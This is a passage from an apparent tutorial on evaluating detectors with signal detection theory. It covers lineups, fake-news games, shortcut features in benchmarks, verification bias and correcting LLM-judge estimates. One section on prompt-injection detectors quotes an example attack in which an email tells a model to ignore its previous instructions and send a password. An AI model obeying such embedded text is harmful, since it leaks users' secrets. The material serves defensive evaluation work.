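The two six-photograph lineups have the same false-alarm rate because in both, the witness picks someone whenever at least one face is familiar enough to pass the threshold. The sequential lineup produces fewer hits because only the witness's first yes counts, so a filler shown before the culprit can be picked even if the culprit would have looked more familiar.

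Counting only a witness's first yes can therefore lower the curve for sequential lineups even if these lineups don't weaken memory or attention. Mickes and colleagues had checked something similar by also crediting witnesses who picked a filler first and then picked the thief with more confidence. This largely removed the visible gap between the curves in the online experiment with fair lineups but made almost no difference in the laboratory.

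Later modelling supports the distinction between sharper judgement and added caution. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?*, built a separate model for each lineup method and fitted both to the studies Palmer and Brewer had used, to eight recent studies and to a new experiment. Witnesses were more cautious with sequential lineups, but there was little or no difference in how well they could tell the culprit from other people.

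So the two sides were partly measuring different things. Police need to compare procedures rather than measure witnesses' memory, so the ROC curve of the whole procedure is the right evidence for them. That evidence does not support the old claim that sequential lineups are more accurate. The size of the simultaneous advantage is less clear, since only one of the three original experiments found a significant one.

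### Games that teach people to spot fake news

The second dispute is about psychological inoculation, the idea that people exposed to a weak dose of manipulation will resist it better later. In *Bad News*, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player is a fake-news producer who must gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques that include emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19.

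For these games, fake items are the positives, and a player flags an item by rating it unreliable. Most of the papers instead count belief in true news as a hit. The area under the ROC curve is the same either way, but the shift those papers call "more conservative" is a greater readiness to flag items.

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) asked more than 14,000 players to rate three fake items and two true ones before and after playing the game *Bad News*. Ratings of the fake items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, and those of the true items changed by no more than 0.04. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) added a control group that played Tetris. Ratings of 18 fake headlines fell further among *Bad News* players, and the researchers concluded that the game made people better at spotting misinformation techniques. Participants also rated three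 true headlines, but the paper includes no analysis of those ratings.

Ratings of fake news alone can't show whether people judge news better or just distrust all of it more. A larger drop in credibility for fake items than for true ones doesn't prove better judgement either, because greater distrust alone can cause it. Similarly, lowering the request filter's threshold, with no other change, raised its hit rate by more than its false-alarm rate.

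The difference matters more outside the laboratory, where most news is true. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 items a person reads are fake, and the person's scores follow the same curves as the filter's. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0 would make this reader reject seven or eight more fake items and 87 more true ones.

### The first reanalysis

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) drew ROC curves from the ratings in five published papers on the two games, including the two papers above, using each point on the seven-point rating scale as a threshold. They calculated an AUC for every participant before and after the game. They also calculated a bias index that runs from −1, for someone who rates everything as true, to +1, for someone who rates everything as fake.

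| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, website players (2019) | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, Basol and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, Basol and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, long-term study (2021) | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, website players (2021) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

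In every group that played one of the inoculation games, bias rose clearly while AUC barely moved. The largest gain in AUC in the table, among the website players of 2019, came from a test with two unusual true items, one about President Trump's wish to build a wall on the Mexican border and the other about Brexit. Players rated these items 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game, and general distrust was unlikely to shake their belief in events they had read about for months. The fake items, which had an average rating of 2.6, were inventions such as a pay dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*.

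This is the same ceiling effect that easy harmless requests caused for the filter, so greater distrust would only appear to help people catch more fake items. When Basol and colleagues used obscure true headlines, including one about the Super Bowl's television ratings, the gain in AUC was too small to distinguish from chance.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then pooled all the experiments. Discrimination rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who had played an inoculation game and by 0.09 among controls. Bias rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls. The difference between players and controls was statistically significant for bias but not for discrimination.

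The title of their paper claims more than these figures can prove. The players' gain of 0.17 was itself significant, and their estimated advantage over controls was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which is easily compatible with a small improvement. The evidence that players became more distrustful is much stronger than the evidence that they learned nothing.

It is also unclear what kind of distrust the games create. Players may see the same evidence as before but demand more of it before calling an item true. Or they may have learned to notice emotional language and polarizing claims, which real newspapers also use, so all news looks less reliable to them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham show that both explanations predict the same ratings. The test could also teach people to answer "fake", since most of its items are fake, but the Tetris groups took the same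 tests and changed less, and *Go Viral!* increased distrust even though half of its test items were true.

### New data with more true items

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes how four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada each repeated the study by Basol and colleagues, with 353 participants in total. The teams used 24 false tweets and raised the number of true ones from 3 to 8, and they planned from the start to analyse both.

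All four teams replicated the original finding that players of *Bad News* believed false tweets less afterwards, but the players also believed true tweets less. Across the teams, ratings fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets than on true ones, of borderline statistical significance. In the combined data, AUC didn't change, and a Bayesian comparison of AUC between players and the Tetris group after the games favoured no difference by about eight to one. Bias rose more among the players than in the Tetris group.

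Iyengar and colleagues (2022) tested 1,002 people in India with Indian headlines. By contrast with the other studies, the ROC reanalysis of their data showed a notable gain in discrimination, of 0.45 standard deviations. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may just have been easier to judge.

*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) tested that explanation by using the same headlines with 150 Indian participants and switching the two sets for half of them. Discrimination changed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Neither that change nor the change in bias was significant, so the game seems to have had no effect in this study.

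Seabrooke and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a change of 0.30 standard deviations. A study of this size would detect a true gain of 0.10 less than a quarter of the time. Their result is therefore strong evidence against the large Indian effect but only weak evidence against a small one.

Their overview of other ROC results does include some small gains. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) concluded that *Bad News* protects players against real misinformation that had gone viral. In the ROC analysis of their first experiment, discrimination rose by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations and bias by 0.37. In the second, discrimination rose by 0.13 with one set of headlines and by a non-significant 0.05 with the other.

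In the largest experiment by Leder and colleagues, people who only played *Bad News* became more distrustful but no better at discriminating. Those who also did exercises with feedback on their answers improved their discrimination by 0.06. In another of their experiments, discrimination improved by 0.19 and distrust fell slightly, but there was no control group.

### The answer from 33 experiments

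Supporters of inoculation then applied signal detection theory to a larger body of data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and short videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and found no increase in bias. They recommend inoculation for wide use.

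A separate project found similar results. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports three randomized trials of a newer game, *Bad Vaxx*, with 2,326 participants. Players of both versions got better at telling vaccine misinformation from other content. The version in which they fought misinformation worked better than the one in which they spread it.

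In the newsletter post *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford praises the larger reanalysis for its open data, open code and preregistration, and says it moved him back towards believing in the method. He remains hesitant because all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, a bigger sample will not remove it. He also mentions an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), which found more scepticism and no improvement in telling true from false.

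### What separates the two sides

The origin of the data can't explain the disagreement by itself, because the critics' first reanalysis also used studies by the supporters. The choice of true items matters more, because when they are almost certainly true, greater distrust can look like a better ability to tell true from false, as it did with the wall and Brexit. Switching from one set of headlines to another can also create or hide a gain unless half of the participants see the sets in reverse order. Pooling 33 experiments doesn't fix these problems if many of the experiments have them.

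The number of true items also affects the critics' results. A test with two true and three fake items has only six pairs to rank, so each person's AUC can take only 13 values, and a single odd answer can change it a lot. This noise widens the spread of people's scores. An effect size in standard deviations is the average gain divided by that spread, so a short test makes a real improvement look smaller. The eight true tweets in the Canadian replications give 192 pairs, which makes their null result more informative than its sample size suggests.

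Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a separate AUC for each person, which requires few assumptions but gives noisy estimates. Simchon and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates many people and experiments together and pulls estimates based on few answers towards the group average. This model can find smaller effects, but how it divides a change between discrimination and bias depends on the distribution it assumes for the scores. The two methods could therefore disagree even about identical ratings.

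Finally, the first reanalysis covered two games, while the 33 experiments also covered videos. Including the videos doesn't explain the conflict, because Simchon and colleagues report better discrimination without added bias for games as well as videos. But an average gain across many interventions doesn't show that *Bad News* itself works.

On present evidence, a large improvement from *Bad News* is unlikely but a small one is possible. Researchers still dispute whether the game also makes people distrust true news, although the Canadian replications found this in all four teams. To settle both questions, supporters and critics could agree in advance on a long list of equally obscure true and fake headlines, swap the sets between the two tests, include a control group, and run both statistical methods on the same ratings.

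## Could the gain come from the test set?

One of the *Bad News* studies included two true items that almost everyone already believed, which made general distrust look like sharper judgement. Other flaws in a test are harder to notice because they can lower both error rates at once, which raises d', J and AUC even though the detector is no better in use and may be worse.

### How both error rates can fall on a test alone

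Suppose a developer takes harmful requests from a hacking forum, where nobody uses capital letters, and harmless ones from a company's customer-service records, where everybody does. The developer retrains the original filter on part of this collection and tests it on the rest. The retrained filter adds 1 to the old score of any request without capitals, so harmful test requests now average 3 and harmless ones still average 0. The developer sets the threshold at 2. Half of real users skip capitals, whether their requests are harmful or harmless.

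| Filter | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 1.5 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Retrained, on the test | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Retrained, in use | 67.1% | 9.1% |

The developer would report fewer misses and fewer false alarms, while real users would get more of both. Missing capitals are a shortcut, a feature that separates positives from negatives in the test but not in use. Keeping the test requests out of training doesn't help, because they come from the same two sources as the training requests.

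Tests of software that recognizes AI-generated images have had this problem. One test set, *GenImage*, contains millions of images and covers eight image generators. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that later analysis found that differences in compression and resolution had distorted results on GenImage. A detector could do well on it by recognizing how a file was saved.

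Test examples that also appear in the training data have a similar effect. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined four datasets used to train and test detectors of security flaws in code. In one of them, 18.9% of the flawed samples in the test set also appeared in the training set, and in another 12.7% did. If the original request filter had memorized 18.9% of the requests of each kind in its test, its hit rate would rise from 69.1% to 75.0% and its false-alarm rate would fall from 6.7% to 5.4%.

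Removing exact copies isn't always enough. A third collection had already been searched for duplicates, but 3.3% remained because the search missed copies that differed only in spacing. Splitting a collection at random can also put the repaired version of a program in the training set and the older, flawed version in the test set, so the detector trains on code written later than the code it is tested on.

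Developers can also cause the problem by fixing errors one at a time. If they train the next version on cases the last one got wrong, or on close variants of them, those errors disappear from the test results. But the detector may still make the same kind of error on every case that nobody has listed.

### Pairs that differ only in the property sought

One way to remove shortcuts is to build the test from pairs of cases that differ only in the property the detector looks for. Programmers produce such pairs whenever they fix a vulnerability, a flaw that attackers can exploit. The fix leaves two versions of the same function (a self-contained piece of a program), one with the flaw and one without.

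Ding and colleagues used these versions in PrimeVul, a collection of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. They removed copies, ignoring differences in spacing, and split the collection by date, with the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing. StarCoder2, a model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 68% on BigVul, an older collection, but the same trained model had an F1 of 3% on PrimeVul.

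Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which by itself lowers F1. But StarCoder2 also missed a larger share of them: with false alarms held to 0.5%, it missed 69% in BigVul and 97% in PrimeVul. PrimeVul also has more accurate labels, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of copies alone.

The test set includes 564 pairs, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired version that share at least 80% of their text. A detector gets a pair right only if it flags the first and passes the second.

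| Detector | Right | Both flagged | Neither flagged | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul | 2.3% | 8.2% | 88.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4, with two examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% |

In most pairs, StarCoder2 flagged neither version. GPT-4 flagged both versions in most pairs. A model can do either without noticing what the repair changed. Random guessing got more pairs right than GPT-4, so Ding and colleagues concluded that even GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, did no better than chance.

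That comparison is too harsh, because guessing also reverses far more pairs. The hit rate is the share of pairs that are right plus the share with both versions flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share reversed plus the share with both flagged. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

J = share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed

For GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning, J is 4.6 percentage points, compared with −2.0 for the random guesses. GPT-4 got 73 pairs right and reversed 47. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, so GPT-4 could tell the versions apart, but only barely.

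Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) make the same correction for 68 newer models in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. They compare each model with a hypothetical one that flags every function with probability p, regardless of its code. The hypothetical model flags both versions in a share p² of pairs, passes both in (1 − p)², gets both right in p(1 − p), and gets both wrong in another p(1 − p). Its J is zero, as it is for any random flagging. For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% confidence interval for J included zero.

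64 of the 68 models also gave the two versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would have if the verdicts were independent. The text that the versions share seems to determine most verdicts.

This was not visible in F1. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both versions, but only 0.16 with how often the model got the pair right. On a set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.67 and Grok 4.3 had almost the same. But GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs, and its J was 9 percentage points, compared with 22 for Grok 4.3.

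A high J on matched pairs is strong evidence that the detector responds to the difference between the two versions, since the text they share can't separate them. That difference may still contain a shortcut. Repairs usually add code, such as a check that a number is within its permitted range, so the repaired version tends to be longer. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested pairs of equal length and measured how often a classifier scored the vulnerable version above the repaired one. A simple classifier based on word frequencies did so in 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. A classifier that read a language model's internal activity did so in 78%, but the signal it used followed the code that repairs add. A detector could therefore pass by recognizing a typical repair without recognizing the flaw.

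Good results on pairs may also not carry over to a new population. CodeGen2.5, another model that Ding and colleagues trained on BigVul, got 40.8% of BigVul's pairs right and reversed 3.5%, for a J of 37 points. On PrimeVul's pairs, its J was about 1 point.

Failure on pairs is ambiguous too, because whether a function is vulnerable often depends on the rest of the program, for instance on whether another function has already checked the input. Ding and colleagues point out that even a person might be unable to decide from a single function. Both studies tested detectors on one function at a time, so neither result applies to a system that can read and run the whole program.

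### A baseline that never sees the evidence

When matched pairs are impossible to build, an evaluator can give the same test to a detector that has no access to the relevant evidence. If this blind baseline does well, something else in the test reveals the answers.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this with detectors that try to tell whether a language or image model was trained on a particular item. Copyright holders could use such detectors to show that a company trained on their work. The relevant evidence is how the model responds to the item, such as the probability it assigns to the text.

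Many companies don't disclose their training data, so researchers put together test sets after the models were trained. One of these, WikiMIA, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as positives, since the models had probably seen them, and pages about events after the start of 2023 as negatives. Anyone can separate most of these pages by looking for dates.

Das and colleagues built blind baselines for eight test sets without consulting any model. Some looked for dates, some learned which words were typical of each group from 80% of the items and classified the remaining 20%, and some searched for rare phrases that occurred almost only in positives. On all eight, a blind baseline beat the best published result. These are six of them:

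| Test set | Measure | Best published detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia pages (WikiMIA) | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Passages from books (BookMIA) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Older books (Gutenberg) | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research papers, all earlier ones against March 2023 | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, February against March 2023 | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
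| Images with captions (LAION-MI) | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |

On the other two sets, the baseline won by less than 0.01 in AUC. Some of the comparisons are inexact because the Gutenberg set and the first set of research papers weren't public, so Das and colleagues rebuilt them from the published descriptions. On the book passages, the baseline could also learn an author's style or the names of characters. When no author appeared in both the training and test data, its AUC fell to 0.803, below the best published detector but still far above chance.

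Careful matching reduced the giveaways but did not remove them. The March 2023 papers were about 25 times as likely as the February ones to mention GPT-4 or to contain a label used for submissions to one conference. For LAION-MI, researchers chose captions that were hard to tell apart on average, but unusual captions still differed, in some cases by a single Russian letter.

The published detectors' scores are therefore not evidence that they worked, because a method that uses no information about the model can score just as well. These results don't prove that the detectors relied on dates or odd words. If they did, they used them less effectively than the simple methods did. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose training data is public and was split from the test data at random. A blind baseline should then have an AUC of about 0.5.

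A detector that does well on a test where the blind baseline performs at chance probably used the evidence the baseline lacked. But this conclusion depends on how strong the baseline is. Das and colleagues deliberately chose simple methods, and a more powerful blind classifier might find clues that theirs missed.

### Answer length as a rival

A weaker version of the same idea is to compare the detector with one obvious feature of the cases. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) did this with detectors of hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered questions from three standard collections. GPT-4o mini judged which answers were wrong.

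The study tested several published detection methods. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Perplexity measures how unlikely the model found its own words, and Eigenscore measures how much its internal activity varies between answers. The rivals used only the number of words or word pieces in the answers. The table gives AUC averaged over the three collections:

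| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Wrong answers tended to be longer, and their lengths varied more. The best published method beat the best length measure by about 0.03 for Llama and 0.02 for Mistral. Eigenscore did slightly worse than length for both models. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may have been largely a complicated way of measuring length.

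Earlier evaluations made length look even more informative. They used a measure called ROUGE and marked an answer wrong if it shared too few words with a short reference answer. Long answers fail this test even when they are correct. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUC on one collection rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the repetition added no new claims.

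Replacing ROUGE with GPT-4o mini's judgements lowered Eigenscore's AUC for Mistral on that collection from 0.87 to 0.67. Perplexity's AUC fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.58. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this drop as 45.9%, but it divides the drop by the lower AUC. As a share of the original AUC, the drop is 31%.

If wrong answers are longer in real use as well as on the test, length is legitimate evidence of error and is easy to measure. It becomes a shortcut when its connection to error depends on how the test marks answers, or when an operator tells the model to be brief and all its answers become short.

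If a detector has a higher AUC than answer length alone, it is using some information besides length on that test. An equal AUC doesn't prove that the detector measures length, because two scores can have the same AUC and make different mistakes. Comparing wrong and correct answers of the same length, much as Cichoń and Dmitruk did with pairs of functions, would settle whether the detector measures only length. It would leave open whether some other simple feature, such as the topic of the question, explains the rest.

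### Fresh cases

None of these checks shows whether a detector will work on material unlike its test set. To find out, an evaluator needs new cases from the setting where people will use the detector.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of suspected deepfakes (videos, recordings and images fabricated or altered with AI). Most came from people who asked the free website TrueMedia.org to check them in 2024. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items using fact-checkers' reports, original sources and visible signs of manipulation, and left out any they couldn't decide on.

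The researchers then ran freely available detectors that had done very well in their original tests, many with an AUC close to 1. On the new material, AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. No detector scored above 0.58, and many were close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

The size of the drop depends partly on who chose the cases. People mostly submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, so both the real and the fake ones were harder than average. A detector might do better on everything posted on a social network, but users would turn to it for the same kind of doubtful items.

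The new material also differed from the old in several ways. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which image detectors did worse on images from unfamiliar generators, and also on images that had only been recompressed or resized. Chandra and colleagues' comparison can't separate these causes. Recompressing the images from the old tests and running the detectors again would show how much of the drop is unrelated to new generators.

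Chandra and colleagues also retrained the free detectors on 60% of the new collection, which improved the detectors' results on the other 40%. This shows that detectors can learn from such material, but it is weaker evidence that they would catch future deepfakes, because both parts come from the same year and the same websites. The collection also keeps slightly different versions of the same item, such as two croppings of one video. Unless the split keeps all versions of an item together, some test items are near copies of training items.

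A later study raised another doubt about the comparison between products. The best commercial image detector had been right 82% of the time, and three retrained free ones between 61% and 69%. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose the training settings for one of the simple free methods more carefully, and it reached 81%. Most of the commercial detector's lead over that method had therefore come from the free method's poor tuning.

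Testing a detector on fresh cases is the most realistic of these checks, but the result goes out of date. New generators will appear, and developers will train on the published cases, so those cases will no longer be a fresh test.

### Decoys at rising distance

Testing a detector on one set of new cases gives a single pair of error rates. Sorting the negatives by how closely they resemble positives shows which kinds the detector gets wrong.

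*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applied this to a problem that delivery companies face. A driver sends a photograph as proof of arrival, and software has to decide whether the driver took it at the right place. Zhang and Wang showed five models a street photograph with the name of a place and asked whether the photographer had been within 150 metres of it. Here a positive is a true claim, and a false alarm is a false claim that the model accepts.

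The false claims named decoys in five distance bands, starting with 150 to 300 metres and ending with 3 to 6 kilometres. Where possible, each decoy was about as common a reference point for giving directions as the true place. Otherwise, a model could have rejected a famous museum just because the photograph showed an ordinary street. The answers came from 100 photographs of 90 sites in 30 cities. In the table, the shares of decoys accepted are calculated from the published values of d' and c:

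| Model | True claims accepted | Decoys accepted, 150–300 m | Decoys accepted, 3–6 km | d', 150–300 m | d', 3–6 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 79% | 19% | 0.68 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 35% | 2% | 0.32 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 26% | 10% | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 61% | 30% | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 72% | 48% | 0.22 | 0.82 |

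Gemini rejected four out of five false claims when the decoys were distant, but accepted four out of five when they were a street or two away. A company that tested it only with distant decoys could truthfully report the first result. For all models together, d' rose steadily with the decoys' distance, from 0.33 to 1.20.

Zhang and Wang also ran two blind controls. When they replaced each photograph with one from another continent, the models accepted 5.0% of the claims, compared with 37.7% of decoys in the main test. With a plain grey image, they accepted none. The grey image is the weaker control, since a model can refuse to confirm anything without a photograph. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did much worse than the average and accepted 18.1% of claims paired with a photograph from the wrong continent. The researchers had decided in advance to declare the whole test invalid if the overall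 figure was above 20%.

They had also decided to call the test informative if d' was below 0.5 for the nearest decoys and above 1.5 for the farthest. The combined results met only the first condition, so the outcome was inconclusive by their rule. Claude Opus 5 was the only model that met both conditions.

If a new version has a higher d' against the nearest decoys, it has become better at the distinction that matters for deliveries. If d' rises only against distant decoys, the new version has become better at catching gross errors. Easy decoys alone would produce a ceiling effect once nearly every model rejected them. But distance is only one source of difficulty, since two streets in the same suburb may look alike even if they are far apart. The test also covers only places popular with tourists, and all its prompts are in English.

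### Harmless text with alarming words

The same approach exposed a shortcut in detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a language model reads. An email might tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and send the attacker a password. Detectors trained on such attacks can learn to treat words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack. Ordinary harmless text rarely includes these words, so testing on it reveals few of the resulting false alarms.

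Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless text to find words typical of attacks. A language model and three human reviewers removed unsuitable words, and GPT-4o mini used the rest to write harmless sentences. The resulting test, NotInject, has 339 sentences, with equal numbers containing one, two and three trigger words. One detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning.

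All four freely available detectors that Li and Liu tested passed fewer than 60% of these sentences, so their false-alarm rates were above 40%. Li and Liu's comparison with 50% for random guessing is not very informative, because NotInject contains no attacks and a detector that never flags anything would score 100%. Li and Liu therefore measured detection of real attacks separately. Two other detectors, LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3, did well on NotInject but missed too many attacks.

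Newer results look much better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-alarm rate of a detector called Granite rose from 1.8% on sentences with one trigger word to 10.6% on sentences with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%, and two other detectors had no false alarms. These results don't cleanly measure progress since 2024, because the 2026 study tested different detectors, including some that look for harmful content in general. NotInject has also been public for two years, so developers may have trained on it or on sentences like it.

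Li and Liu chose not to train their own detector on NotInject because, they said, that would make the comparison unfair. Instead, they fed the detector every word piece in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing combinations of the flagged pieces, and added those sentences to the training data.

This search could uncover trigger words that nobody had listed, so it is better than correcting known errors one by one. But GPT-4o mini wrote both the training and test sentences, in both cases by combining one, two or three suspicious words. The detector could have learned to recognize that model's style of harmless sentence as well as to read trigger words in context.

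*CAPTURE* (2025) used NotInject's trigger words to generate harmless sentences for both training and testing a new detector. Good results on that test would show that the detector had learned to tolerate those words in that kind of sentence. To test whether it had stopped relying on trigger words in general, an evaluator would need harmless text that people wrote for their own purposes, containing trigger words that were absent from the training sentences.

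## What if the labels are wrong or incomplete?

To count misses and false alarms, an evaluator has to know which cases are actually positive. Usually the evaluator has only labels, which may come from a biopsy, a human reviewer, other software or a search of later medical records. The measured hit rate is the share of cases labelled positive that the detector flags, so it can rise because the labelling changed, even if the detector flags exactly the same cases.

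### Checking only some of the cases

Checking a case can be expensive or harmful. Doctors don't take a biopsy from every woman with a clear mammogram, and a company may not have the staff to review every request its filter lets through.

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and flags 70 of the harmful ones. Reviewers check every flagged request but only a random tenth of the rest, so they find about 3 of the 30 harmful requests the filter missed. The filter then appears to catch 70 of 73 harmful requests, or 96%, when it really catches 70%.

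Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when the detector's verdict affects whether a case gets checked. If the company halves its checks on passed requests, reviewers will find only one or two misses, and the reported hit rate will rise to about 98% with no change to the filter. The bias can also hide real progress. An older filter that caught only 50 of the 100 harmful requests would have scored 50 / 55, or 91%, so a 20-point gain would look like five points.

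The effect on the false-alarm rate depends on what the company does with the requests that nobody checked:

| Calculation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels for all requests | 70% | 5.0% | 2.17 |
| Checked requests only | 96% | 34.5% | 2.14 |
| Unchecked requests counted as harmless | 96% | 5.0% | 3.38 |

Leaving out the unchecked requests raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, much as a lower threshold would, and d' hardly changes. Counting them as harmless is more misleading because it inflates the hit rate without changing the false-alarm rate, which makes the filter seem to discriminate much better than it does.

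If the reviewers chose their tenth at random, they can correct the hit rate by counting each miss they find ten times, which gives 70 / (70 + 30), or 70%. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on about three misses. Finding one would give 88%, and finding six would give 54%. If the reviewers picked the most suspicious requests instead, multiplying by ten would overestimate the number of misses.

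Medical researchers often wait for missed cancers to be diagnosed instead of checking for them. Many cancers that screening misses later cause symptoms, so the researchers search health records for diagnoses in the months or years after the test. Chubak, Burnett-Hartman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating cancer screening sensitivity and specificity using healthcare utilization data*, call this period the accuracy assessment interval. If it is too short, some missed cancers won't have been diagnosed yet, and the hit rate will look too high. Cancers that developed after the test are counted as misses if the interval is too long.

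### A judge that makes mistakes

Developers of language models often use another language model as a judge to label thousands of answers. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful. If the judge detects 90% of these and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, its estimate of the harmful share will be 9.9% (0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1%). This is close to the true 10% because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

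Now suppose the developer trains the model to write in a calmer, more formal style. The model gives just as many harmful answers as before, but the judge now catches only 70% of them because of the new style. The rate measured by the judge is 7.9%, so the developer could wrongly announce that harmful answers had fallen by a fifth.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

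true share = (reported share − judge's false-alarm rate) / (judge's hit rate − judge's false-alarm rate)

The formula comes from solving the sum above for the true share. For the first model, it gives (9.9 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 10%. To estimate the judge's two rates, researchers ask people to label a calibration set, a smaller collection of answers that the judge also labels.

The correction fails if the developer keeps using the old calibration set after changing the model's style. With the old rates, the formula turns 7.9% into (7.9 − 1) / (90 − 1), or 7.8%, which seems to confirm the false improvement. With the judge's new hit rate, it gives (7.9 − 1) / (70 − 1), or 10% again.

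Lee and colleagues state that the formula assumes the judge has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on the calibration set as on the test. They acknowledge that the length or style of an answer may influence a judge, so anyone who compares two models should calibrate the judge on answers from both. The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

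The Rogan and Gladen formula doesn't require the calibration set and the test set to have the same share of harmful answers. Several other correction methods do. In a simulation that kept the share of positives at 50% in the test set and varied it from 25% to 75% in the calibration set, those methods became biased but the formula did not.

The corrected share is still uncertain. With 1,000 test answers and a calibration set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected 10% extends about three percentage points either way. A small error in the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate has a large effect on the corrected share, because nine out of ten answers are harmless. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the human labelling would therefore devote about three-quarters of it to harmless answers.

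They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the uncorrected win-rate estimates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. But none of the seven judges they assessed on this task was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one based on the human labels alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on positives and negatives, the correction can improve on human labels alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time.

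### A standard with the same faults

Sometimes the labels come from a second detector of the same kind. Suppose 200 of 1,000 cases are positive, and detectors A and B each catch 70% of the positives and flag 5% of the negatives. An evaluator who has no better labels treats B's verdicts as the truth:

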